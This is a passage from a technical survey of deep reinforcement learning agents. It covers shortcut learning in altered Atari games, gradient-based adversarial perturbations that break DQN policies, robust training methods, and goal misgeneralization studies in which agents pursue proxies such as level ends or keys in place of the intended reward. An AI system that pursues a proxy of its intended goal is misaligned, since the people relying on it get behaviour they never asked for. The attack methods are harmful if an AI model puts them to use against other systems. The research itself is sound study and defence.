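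The people and the agents also played under different conditions. People read an explanation of the game, and the sample page for *Freeway* told them that the cars would be stopped. They had 15 minutes to adjust to the change, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. Because the people all played the changed version last, practice may have raised their later scores and tiredness may have lowered them. Blüml and colleagues mention tiredness as a possible reason for the decline in *Ms. Pac-Man*. A fairer comparison would give some people the changed version first and let the agents continue learning for the same 15 minutes.

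The size of the drop in score also depends on the details of the test. The masking and HackAtari studies both took their DQN and C51 agents from the same public collection and made the opponent in *Pong* stand still in the same way. In the masking study by Blüml and colleagues, the DQN's score fell from 21 to 3.4 and C51's from 20.8 to 18. In the HackAtari study, the DQN's score fell from 19 to -15 and C51's from 5 to -13. C51 thus appears to hardly need the opponent's movement in the masking study but to be barely able to play without it in the HackAtari study.

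One known difference is that the masking study switched off the random repetition of actions during testing. The reported training lengths also differ, at 40 million and 200 million frames, so the agents may have differed too. The results for the shifted shields show a similar disagreement. In the masking study, the DQN scored 1,035 in *Space Invaders* before a one-pixel shift and 1,051 after it.

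### Why *Pong* is the stronger case

The evidence for a shortcut is better in *Pong* than in most of the other games because it includes more than a lower score. The opponent's paddle almost perfectly predicts the ball's height, an interpretable agent compared its own paddle with the opponent's, and agents trained without seeing the opponent kept their skill when it disappeared. Blüml and colleagues also cite earlier work in which deep agents trained on the altered versions of *Pong* played them as well as the original, so such networks are able to learn the altered games. The conclusion that the tree agents used a shortcut is hard to avoid. A shortcut is also the most likely explanation for the DQNs' lower scores, though unfamiliar screens may account for part of the drop.

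Making the opponent stand still is a better test than making it invisible, because every frame still contains two paddles and a ball that look as they did in training. However, their arrangement can be unfamiliar, since in normal play the opponent is rarely far from the ball's height as the ball approaches the agent.

A more informative test would record where the agent's paddle is when it misses. If the agent uses the opponent to locate the ball, its paddle should be too high when the opponent has stopped above the ball's height and too low when the opponent has stopped below it. If the unfamiliar screen merely disrupts the agent's play, there is no reason to expect its misses to follow this pattern. For a DQN, a researcher could also pause the game, move only the opponent's paddle by a few pixels, and record the Q-values for moving up and down. If this changes which Q-value is higher, the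 network is using the opponent to choose its action, and the size of the movement needed shows how strongly. Neither the 2024 study nor the two that followed report such measurements, although HackAtari's access to the console's memory would make them easy to collect.

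## Small adversarial perturbations and non-robust features

A DQN that wins every point in *Pong* can lose every point if someone changes each pixel of its input by at most one shade of grey out of 256, a difference people can't see. Researchers call a small change chosen to make a network fail an adversarial perturbation.

A small adversarial perturbation may exploit a faint pattern that helps predict reward, or an accident of one network's weights. The network depends on the pattern in ordinary play only in the first case. There is good evidence of both in image classifiers, but the evidence for DQNs is less direct.

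### How tiny changes add up

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the fast gradient sign method, which came from image classification, to game-playing agents:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\theta$ is the network's parameters and $y$ is its output, a set of weights on the actions. The loss $J$ grows as the preferred action becomes less likely. The perturbation $\eta$ makes each pixel brighter or darker by $\epsilon$, whichever increases the loss.

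A greedy agent's choice stays the same under most tiny changes, so its gradient would be zero. To get a usable gradient, Huang and colleagues converted the Q-values into probabilities $p_a$ with a softmax function. For the greedy action $a^*$, this gives

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_a p_a \nabla_x Q(x,a) - \nabla_x Q(x,a^*)$$

If a pixel raises every Q-value equally, the two terms cancel. The method therefore targets the advantages and ignores the state value.

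The input is 84 × 84 × 4, or 28,224, numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Suppose the gap between the two best Q-values is a weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight either 0.002 or -0.002. Suppose also that the gap on the current screen is 0.04, the average that Wang and colleagues measured in *Seaquest*.

| Change to the input | Change in the gap |
|---|---|
| One number goes from 0 to 1 | 0.002 |
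| Every number changes by 0.001 in a random direction | typically 0.0003 |
| Every number changes by 0.001 in the direction that narrows the gap | 0.056 |

Only the last change reverses the order of the two actions. It is 168 times as large as the typical random change. The total effect of coordinated changes grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while random changes mostly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of that number. Real DQNs aren't linear, but Huang and colleagues note that deep networks often behave linearly over surprisingly large regions.

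### DQNs beside policy-gradient agents

Huang and colleagues used the same convolutional design for all their agents, which they trained on *Chopper Command*, *Pong*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders* with DQN, A3C and TRPO, a forerunner of PPO. In many cases, a perturbation with $\epsilon$ = 0.001 cut the score by at least half. A change that small is about a quarter of one grey level, so saving the altered frame as an 8-bit image would erase it, and the researchers had to add it directly to the network's input.

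The DQN, A3C and TRPO agents were all vulnerable, but the DQNs were more so, especially in *Pong*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*. One possible reason is that a DQN picks the action with the highest estimated value, so a tiny change to the input can switch its choice when two actions have nearly equal values. A3C and TRPO learn action probabilities, which the same change might shift only slightly. Huang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they used at most three agents for each game and algorithm.

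Changing a few pixels by a large amount did even more damage than spreading the same total change over the whole screen. In *Pong*, one such perturbation drew a fake ball below the real one, and the DQN missed. This mistake is easy to understand because the network responded to something that looked like a ball. Mistakes caused by a change of 0.001 spread over the whole screen can't be explained this way.

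Perturbations computed for one agent also harmed agents trained from different random starting weights, and to a lesser extent agents trained with a different algorithm. A weakness specific to one network's weights shouldn't affect another network, so these agents must have shared some weaknesses.

### Useful patterns and accidental weak spots

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers are easy to fool partly because they have learned something true about their data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label. It is also non-robust if the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$ reverses that correlation:

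$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_\delta\, y f(x+\delta)\right] < 0$$

For example, suppose that 1,000 pixels are brighter than average by 0.0005 in every image of one class and darker by 0.0005 in every image of the other. Their sum is then 0.5 above or below its average, which identifies the class perfectly. Changing each pixel by 0.001 can turn either sum into the other.

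To test whether real perturbations contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For example, they would perturb a picture of a dog until a trained network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". The resulting training set looked mislabelled to a person. When the researchers chose the false labels at random, a new network trained on this set still correctly classified 63.3 percent of ordinary test photographs, compared with 95.3 percent after ordinary training and 10 percent expected from guessing.

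In a harder version, all the pictures from one class received the same false label, so their visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still reached 43.7 percent accuracy. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help identify the real classes.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues distinguish perturbations that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of a single network. To tell them apart, they showed each perturbed image to four other networks, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. If the perturbation changes a real feature of the data, the other networks should respond to it too.

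At a limit of 3/255 per pixel, about 40 percent of the successful perturbations had hardly any effect on the other networks. At 8/255, only 0.2 percent did. Crawford and colleagues also repeated the experiment with random false labels and got 62.0 percent accuracy. When they used perturbations designed not to affect the other networks, accuracy fell to 11.3 percent, close to guessing. Atari studies usually allow changes of 1/255 or less. Such small limits may favour bugs, although limits for small photographs and stacks of game frames aren't directly comparable.

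In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question how useful non-robust features are outside classification. They trained networks with four different objectives on CIFAR-10 images that contained mostly robust or mostly non-robust features. With the least favourable objective, training on the robust images gave 79 percent of the accuracy that training on ordinary images did, while training on the non-robust images gave 31 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training objective. However, they had extracted the features from classifiers, so one might expect other objectives to make less use of them.

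### From image labels to return

In a value network, return takes the place of the label. A faint pattern could predict the return without predicting which action is better, just as a background colour can identify a short level. The theory therefore needs one version for patterns that predict how much reward is coming and another for patterns that predict which action will earn more.

Atari screens also leave less room for faint but informative patterns than photographs do. They consist mostly of flat areas in a few colours, and large parts never change. In a linear model, the weight on an input that is always 0 in training stays at its random starting value, because its gradient is the error multiplied by the input. An attacker can exploit this weight even though it has nothing to do with reward. The argument applies less directly to convolutional layers, because they reuse their filters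 across the screen, but the layer that follows them has separate weights for each position.

A DQN might therefore combine a reliable ball detector with thousands of meaningless weights. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition could count such a combination as a useful non-robust feature. In their experiments on photographs, this can't be the whole explanation, because a new network trained on the relabelled images learned to recognize real classes, which meaningless patterns couldn't have taught it.

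The same test could be run on return. A researcher could perturb a screen that was followed by a return of 2 until a trained DQN predicts 8, and then train a new network to output 8 for it. If the new network, trained on many such screens, could predict returns on ordinary screens, the perturbations must have contained patterns that predict reward. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Korkmaz, who has studied perturbations of Atari agents in several papers, reports such a test.

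### One perturbation for many screens

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2021) tested whether a perturbation computed for one screen also works on others. Korkmaz trained double DQNs on six Atari games, computed a perturbation for a random screen and added it to every screen of another game. The perturbation was small enough that random noise of the same overall size had little effect.

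The table shows the loss of score for perturbations computed with one of two methods. A loss of 0 means the perturbation had no effect, and 1 means the agent did as badly as if it had always chosen its worst action.

| Game | New perturbation for each screen | One from the same game | One from a different game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| *Crazy Climber* | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
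| *Road Runner* | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| *Bank Heist* | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| *James Bond* | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| *Time Pilot* | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

A single fixed perturbation often did more harm than one tailored to each screen. In *James Bond*, the fixed perturbation kept pushing the agent towards the same action, so the agent didn't jump far enough over obstacles. In *Crazy Climber*, 71 percent of the changed actions became the same action, and the agent got stuck. The other method gave less consistent results. Its perturbations from a different game caused a loss of 0.97 in *Pong* but less than 0.04 in *Bank Heist*, *Crazy Climber* and *Time Pilot*.

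Korkmaz argues that the consistent push towards one action is evidence of a non-robust feature that the network uses to choose that action. But a linear network would show the same push even if it had learned nothing useful. If $Q(s,a) = w_a \cdot s$, adding a small multiple of $w_b$ to any screen usually raises the value of action $b$ more than the values of other actions, whether $w_b$ encodes a predictive pattern or random values left over from initialization.

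Patterns that predict return also don't easily explain the transfer between games, since there is no obvious reason why a pattern that predicts return in *Crazy Climber* would also predict it in *Road Runner*. The networks may share weaknesses because they have similar designs and receive images processed in the same way. Korkmaz attributes the weaknesses to the games and found similar results with other variants of DQN, but these variants have much in common. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets the shared directions as a sign that the agents learn an approximately linear structure.

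### Q-learning with perturbed observations

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines the task as a state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which an adversary replaces the agent's observation of the true state $s$ with some $\hat{s}$ from a permitted set $B(s)$. The agent chooses its action based on $\hat{s}$, but the environment continues from $s$.

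A policy that resists an adversary can have a lower value when there is no adversary. In one example with three states, the adversary can disguise any state as any other. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the best ordinary policy has a value of 100 in every state, but the adversary can reduce this to 0 by making the agent take the wrong action every time. A policy that chooses actions at random has a value of 50 with or without the adversary, because it ignores the observation. Zhang and colleagues also proved that some decision processes with this kind of adversary have no policy that is best in every state.

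Their robust version of DQN, SA-DQN, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\max\left\{\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)}\,\max_{a \neq a^*}\, Q(\hat{s},a) - Q(\hat{s},a^*),\; -c\right\}$$

Here $a^*$ is the greedy action on the true screen, and $c$ is a small positive number. The penalty is lowest when the value of $a^*$ exceeds that of every other action by at least $c$ on every permitted version of the screen. It pushes the network toward selecting $a^*$ on all of these versions, whether or not $a^*$ is the correct action.

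The table shows average scores with and without perturbations, which change each pixel by at most 1/255 and are computed by repeated gradient steps. This version of SA-DQN calculates bounds on the Q-values for all screens within that limit, so it can guarantee that some actions won't change.

| Game | DQN, unperturbed | DQN, perturbed | SA-DQN, unperturbed | SA-DQN, perturbed | Actions guaranteed |
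|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | 21.0 | -21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| *Freeway* | 34.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| *Bank Heist* | 1,308 | 56 | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |

SA-DQN scored a few points lower in ordinary *Freeway* and *Bank Heist*, but these perturbations barely affected its performance. In *Road Runner*, it scored 44,638 without them and 44,732 with them, although only 47.5 percent of its actions were guaranteed to stay the same under perturbation. Training a DQN with perturbations on half its frames worked badly. When perturbed, it still lost every point in *Pong*, and its *Road Runner* score fell from 22,944 to 14.

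Later methods changed what the network minimizes. RADIAL, from 2021, calculates the range of Q-values that each action could have under perturbation and penalizes overlap between the ranges. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) introduced CAR-DQN, which aims to reduce the largest error in the Bellman equation instead of the average. If a network is wrong by 1 on one screen in 10,000 and exact on the rest, its mean squared error is 0.0001, but an attacker needs only the one bad screen. The paper also proves that, under a consistency assumption, the best robust policy is the same as the best ordinary one. The assumption doesn't hold in the three-state example, where the adversary could disguise states that require different actions. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends the approach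 to PPO.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) says that early robust methods failed against stronger attacks, which led researchers to train agents against adversaries that also learn. It reports that WocaR-RL, which can be combined with DQN, performs well on tasks with large inputs and discrete actions. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an image-generating model to alter screens beyond the 1/255 limit in the same four games that Zhang and colleagues studied. But small gradient-based perturbations are still a common test. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library for comparing attacks and defences, includes three kinds and demonstrates one on a DQN.

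### What robust agents become sensitive to

Agents trained to resist one kind of perturbation can become more sensitive to others. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, computed the smallest perturbations that changed the actions of ordinary double DQNs and of agents trained with SA-DQN's method. The perturbations for the robust agents had more broad, smooth variation in brightness and less fine detail than those for the ordinary agents.

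Korkmaz reports that perturbations within the 1/255 limit still changed the robust agents' actions. No perturbation within that limit can change an action that has a valid guarantee, so the affected actions presumably had none. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of SA-DQN that has no guarantee for any of its actions.

Korkmaz then set one pixel at a time to black and checked whether the agent's action changed. If it did, Korkmaz recorded how much worse the new action was according to the network's Q-values for the original screen. In *Pong*, the ordinary agent's sensitivity was spread as widely as if about 2,480 pixels mattered equally, while the robust agent's was spread as if only about 4 did. In *Road Runner*, the ordinary agent was most sensitive to an area it could never enter. In *Bank Heist*, it was sensitive to the fuel gauge, which is a sensible cue because the player loses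 a life when the fuel runs out.

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) compared ordinary agents with SA-DQN and RADIAL agents on simpler changes, such as rotating the screen slightly or making it brighter. Shifting the *Bank Heist* screen by one pixel in each direction reduced the scores of all three types by at least 98 percent. Blurring it reduced the ordinary and RADIAL agents' scores by about 98 percent but the SA-DQN agent's score by less than 1 percent.

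Korkmaz concludes that robust training makes agents more fragile than ordinary training. The results at these fixed settings don't show this clearly, since most changes ruined every agent's play. Varying the strength of the changes gave better evidence, because over a range of brightness increases the robust agents' play collapsed while the ordinary agents were hardly affected. This fits the earlier finding about smooth perturbations, since a uniform change in brightness is the smoothest possible perturbation.

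### Invisible patterns, visible cues and gradient maps

A DQN may represent the ball in *Pong* even if an adversarial perturbation succeeds against it. On ordinary screens, the ball's position may be decodable from the activations, and the Q-values may follow it accurately. If the perturbation exploits a predictive pattern, the network also uses that pattern in ordinary play, so some of what looks like tracking the ball may be tracking the pattern. A perturbation can also exploit a meaningless weight on a pixel that is always black in ordinary play, and setting that weight to zero would leave ordinary play unchanged.

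Crawford and colleagues' test could help separate these cases in DQNs. A researcher would compute a perturbation for one DQN, apply it to the inputs of several others trained from different starting weights, and check whether their advantages shift the same way. Huang and colleagues measured only the effect on scores, which can fall for many reasons.

Visible cues are easier to study than invisible patterns. An experimenter can move the opponent's paddle in the console's memory and predict which way the agent will miss. An invisible pattern needn't correspond to any object or variable in the game, so the experimenter can't remove it by changing the rules or covering part of the screen. Agents that pass every test on altered games may therefore still be vulnerable to perturbations.

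Gradient saliency maps use the same kind of gradients as the perturbations, but people tend to look for the bright areas. Suppose the ball covers 8 of the 28,224 inputs, each with a weight of 0.05 in the gap between the values of the two best actions, and every other input has a weight of 0.002 or -0.002. On the map, the ball is 25 times as bright as anything else. But if every input changes by 0.001 in the most harmful direction, the ball's pixels change the gap by 0.0004 and the rest of the screen changes it by 0.056, about 140 times as much.

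Faint speckle that looks like noise can therefore accurately show what the output is sensitive to, and smoothing it away may make the map less faithful. Ilyas and colleagues argue that we can't expect explanations to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network as long as networks rely on non-robust features.

Robust training might make the maps easier to read. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, in a simple model with two classes of random points, it can bring the gradient closer to the direction from one class's average to the other's. But in Korkmaz's single-pixel test on *Freeway*, the pixels that most affected the robustly trained agent formed a regular grid, while the ordinary agent was most sensitive to the part of the screen where it was playing.

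## Does greedy action pursue reward or its correlates when the game changes?

A DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so it would pursue reward if its Q-values were exact in every state. A trained network's estimates are accurate at best on screens like those it trained on. On other screens, its choices depend on which cues it uses to estimate value. In the best-known demonstration of this problem, agents that had learned to collect a coin at the end of each level ran past the coin when researchers moved it. Those agents used PPO, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a DQN.

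### From exact Q-values to a trained network

The argument that greedy action maximizes reward rests on the definition of the exact Q-values, $Q^*(s,a)$. Whatever an agent wants, it earns the highest possible return from every state if it always takes the action with the highest exact Q-value. Return here means the discounted sum of clipped rewards.

If the state includes the coin's position, an exact table of Q-values has the right entry for a coin in any position, including those the agent has never encountered. But the table is exact only for the rewards that defined it, so if touching the coin starts to subtract points, the old Q-values still lead the agent to the coin.

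Small errors in Q-values do limited harm. If every Q-value is within $e$ of the correct one, a greedy agent can choose a wrong action only if its true value is within $2e$ of the best action's. Over a whole game, the losses add up to at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 when $e$ is 0.01 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. This guarantee requires accuracy in every state the agent might enter, which training doesn't ensure.

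Witty and colleagues divide a game's states according to how an agent could reach them. The agent reaches on-policy states by following its own policy and could reach off-policy states only by acting differently. Unreachable states, such as an *Amidar* board with a segment filled in before play begins, make sense under the game's rules but can't arise from its starting positions. For each group, Witty and colleagues ask whether the agent's estimates match the return it then earns, and whether that return is close to the best possible.

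A table of Q-values could pass this test in off-policy states if the agent explored all of them. Unreachable states never appear in training, so an agent can do well in them only if it generalizes. The *Amidar* DQN did badly in such states, and worst in those where its last hidden layer's activations were furthest from any it had produced in training.

### A coin and a direction

Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so moving right was correct. The network computes

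$$Q(s,a) = 5 + w\,c + (1-w)\,d$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the action moves the agent toward the coin and -1 if it moves the agent away from it, and $d$ is 1 for moving right and -1 for moving left. The weight $w$ sets how much the estimate depends on the coin. In training, $c$ and $d$ are always equal, so the estimate is 6 for moving right and 4 for moving left, whatever the value of $w$. The table shows what happens when the coin is at the left end, where the correct values are 4 for moving right and 6 for moving left.

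| $w$ | Move right | Move left | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | Right |
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 4.8 | Right |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 5.2 | Left |
| 1 | 4.0 | 6.0 | Left |

The agent goes to the coin only if $w$ is above one half. At $w = 0.6$ it makes the right choice even though both of its estimates are wrong by 0.8, so reaching the coin doesn't show that the network has learned the correct values.

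The training data can't determine $w$, but training still produces some value. Suppose the two cues have separate weights that start at zero, and the direction signal is twice as strong as the coin signal. Gradient descent then changes the direction weight twice as fast, and each unit of that weight has twice the effect. Direction therefore contributes four times as much as the coin, which makes $w$ equal to 0.2, and the network learns to go right because the direction signal is stronger.

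In this example, even a few levels with the coin on the left would rule out every $w$ except 1, although the network would learn more slowly from a few than from many.

### CoinRun with the coin moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran a version of this experiment in *CoinRun*. The agent starts at the left of each level and earns 10 points for touching the coin, which ends the game. During training the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The researchers trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then tested them with the coin in random places.

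The agents still crossed the levels skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization: an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but appears to use them for the wrong goal. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels, the agents did much better, and more randomization helped further.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. To measure how often, the researchers also tested with an invisible coin. Agents missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one, even when every training level had the coin at the end. The coin therefore seems to have influenced the agents somewhat, but not enough to outweigh their tendency to move right.

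In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with V-MPO, which also trains a policy and a value estimate together. They averaged results over ten training runs, with 1,000 test games for each. Their agents also ran to the end of the level, but scored nearly the same whether or not the coin was visible, so the coin had little or no influence on them. Training with coins spread over the last fifth of each level was enough to make agents collect coins anywhere.

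Langosco and colleagues then examined the critic on 950 images from different stages of a level. Its estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no detectable difference. Saliency maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. Hilton and colleagues had found a coin feature in their *CoinRun* critic, and the critic's estimate rose when something in the background activated that feature. Both findings can be true, because a coin could raise the estimate on some screens while its average effect is too small to detect.

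Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to find out whether the actor was heading for the wall or just moving right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, although the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. They conclude that the actor and the critic had learned different proxies. These proxies never conflicted in training, because moving right always brought the agent closer to the wall and the game ended there.

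A DQN uses the same Q-values to predict reward and to choose actions, but it could still behave in the same way. The highest Q-value on each screen could peak at the wall while "right" remained the top-ranked action on every screen beyond it. Exact Q-values would rule this out, because the Bellman equation ties an action's value to the value of the next screen. But a network's outputs need not satisfy that equation on screens that never occurred in training.

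### Which proxy an agent learns

Langosco and colleagues also tested other kinds of proxy. They trained PPO agents in mazes where the reward, a piece of cheese, was always in the top right corner. The agents kept going to that corner even after the cheese was moved. Agents still relied on location when the cheese was placed anywhere within a small region near the corner during training, and stopped only when the region was quite large.

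In a game of keys and chests, opening a chest requires a key and is the only way to earn a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they couldn't use. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

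The researchers expect a network to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the real goal or occurs more often in training. Keys meet the second condition because an agent picks up a key before each reward. Both explanations of the results are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them by varying simplicity and frequency separately.

Chance can also affect which correlate of reward an agent pursues. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a red line or a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time, which suggested a general preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* describes a follow-up with more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. The agents had learned to detect the goal through one colour channel of the image, and the choice of channel was arbitrary. Retraining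 with a different random seed could change which object an agent preferred, so a single trained agent is poor evidence of what an algorithm tends to learn.

An agent can learn a proxy even when a few training examples contradict it. Suppose the coin is on the left in one level out of 100. An agent that always goes right still averages 9.9 points out of 10, so correcting it would raise the average by at most 0.1 points. But its regret, the gap between its return and the best possible, is 10 points on the exceptional level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes expected return, but not when it approximately minimizes the worst expected regret.

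In grid worlds, methods that select training levels by regret were more robust than random selection, although they didn't always find a policy with the lowest worst-case regret. The usual DQN loss is also an average, so it gives rare levels little weight.

### The nearest test of a DQN

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) provides the closest comparison of a DQN and PPO on this question. It trains both in small grid worlds to study proxies that agents create through their own habits. In one world, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must reach the goal of that colour at the far end. The agent gains 1 point for reaching the correct goal, loses 1 point for reaching the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for every step. The network receives past observations, so it can use the signal later in the maze.

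An agent that has learned the task goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one. Its location then shows which signal it saw, so it can ignore the signal. The researchers tested whether agents relied on location by adding ice that pushed them from one path to the other. PPO agents at first improved both with and without ice. Once they had settled on their usual paths, they got worse on the ice, often heading for the wrong goal.

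The DQN agents still performed optimally in both versions long after they had learned the task, but this depended on the replay memory. A DQN whose memory held 100,000 steps kept its performance on the ice, while one whose memory held 10,000 got worse. The agents stopped exploring after 20,000 steps, so the smaller memory contained no exploratory steps by step 30,000, while the larger one kept some until step 120,000. When the researchers let agents with the small memory continue to take random actions 10 percent of the time, they coped with the ice again.

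A standard Atari DQN also loses its early exploratory experience, since it trains on far more frames than its memory holds, but it keeps taking some random actions. Whether those actions would prevent such habits on Atari is unknown, because Suau and colleagues tested only simple grid worlds. *Breaking Habits* (2025) continues this work by studying how the advantage function affects which features agents learn. The advantage is a natural choice because earlier researchers had interpreted it as a measure of an action's causal effect on return.

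The good results for DQNs don't predict how a DQN would behave in *CoinRun*. In the icy maze, an agent that explores will sometimes take the upper path after a purple signal, which breaks the link between location and signal. In *CoinRun*, the designers put the coin at the end of every level and the agent can't move it, so even a varied replay memory would contain no example of a coin anywhere else.

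Repeating the other Procgen experiments with a DQN would be harder. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that value-based agents do much worse than policy-based ones in *Maze*, *Heist*, *Chaser* and *Miner*. The cheese experiment used *Maze*, and the keys-and-chests game was adapted from *Heist*. A value-based agent that missed the cheese might simply be bad at mazes. *CoinRun* isn't among the four games, so it would be a better place to start.

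### Is reward what the agent optimizes?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that we shouldn't expect a trained agent to have reward as its goal. Reward changes the network during training so that some actions become more likely in some situations. If a robot earns reward for putting away rubbish, training strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, and these may involve rubbish and bins but not reward. Turner uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both.

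Training selects agents that earn a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, agents that seek red objects do as well as agents that seek reward. The same is true in the corridor example, where every value of $w$ earns the same reward in training.

Turner discusses one value-based method, value iteration, which keeps a table of values and repeatedly passes them back to earlier states. After enough rounds, a large reward anywhere raises the value of every state that leads to it. An agent following such a table would travel across the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. Turner answers that this guarantee depends on conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying every action. In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient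 methods such as PPO, which leaves DQNs outside its stated scope.

Some contributors to the discussion thread *when is reward ever the optimization target* treat agents that choose actions by predicted reward as a different case. One argues that an agent optimizes reward if it picks the action with the highest estimated sum of future rewards and its estimates are fairly accurate. Another defines optimization as selecting the best available alternative and applies this definition to AlphaGo, a Go program that searches through possible future moves.

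By that definition, a greedy DQN does optimize something, but it maximizes its own estimate, so the argument depends mostly on the condition about accuracy. A network with $w = 0$ explicitly predicts reward, yet the agent using it walks away from the coin. The explicit prediction is useful mainly to researchers, who can detect the error by comparing the prediction with the reward that follows. They can't do this with an actor, because it doesn't predict reward.

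In an example from the thread, a network learns to choose between two levers, of which only the left one gives reward, and then the reward moves to the right one. If the network's weights are frozen and its input doesn't change, it will keep choosing left forever, whether it is a policy network or a DQN. The DQN's estimate for the left lever stays at 1. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input, and that experienced such swaps in training, can switch after a few failures without changing its weights. It responds to reward itself, even if it was trained with a policy-gradient method.

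An agent that observes its rewards can still pursue a correlate of reward when the game changes. Shah and colleagues describe an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, usually by following an expert that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following as its score fell. The agent's input included the negative rewards, but following had been safe in training.

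Another view is that "pursuit" is the wrong word for what a fitted function does. In *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, Turner recommends calling a trained network a policy, because "agent" assumes that it acts like one. Shah and colleagues keep the word "goal", but they count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, whether or not the network represents or desires that goal.

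Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that model-free agents show a form of intentionality even though they don't plan explicitly. They compare the agents' behaviour to System 1, the fast and automatic side of human thinking.

The word "pursue" is harmless as a description of a DQN's behaviour, but misleading if it suggests that the network stores a separate goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes planning agents that have one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarded. If the reward model is wrong, improving the world model makes such an agent more competent at pursuing the wrong goal. A DQN doesn't have these two separate models, because each Q-value combines what will happen with how much reward it will bring. A researcher therefore has to infer any goal from the agent's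 choices.

### Telling a proxy from a breakdown

An agent may score poorly after the game changes because it is competently pursuing a proxy or because it no longer does anything sensible. Definitions that mention only rewards can't separate these cases. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on solving goal misgeneralization in that game, defines the problem as an agent acting in both training and testing as if it were maximizing a reward other than the intended one. But an agent that stands still maximizes a reward for standing still, so the definition must restrict which rewards count.

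Langosco and colleagues do this by comparing two explanations of the agent's path, $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first probability is that of the path if the agent is trying to earn some reward $R$ from a fixed list, and the second is that of the path if the agent is following some simple rule $d$. The weights $\eta$ reflect how plausible each reward or rule is beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low and the first probability is higher than the second.

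The experiment used a 20-by-20 grid, where each possible goal was to reach one square. The table gives negative log probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Seeking a goal | Following a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal's old position | 14.1 | 30 |
| Wanders until it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |

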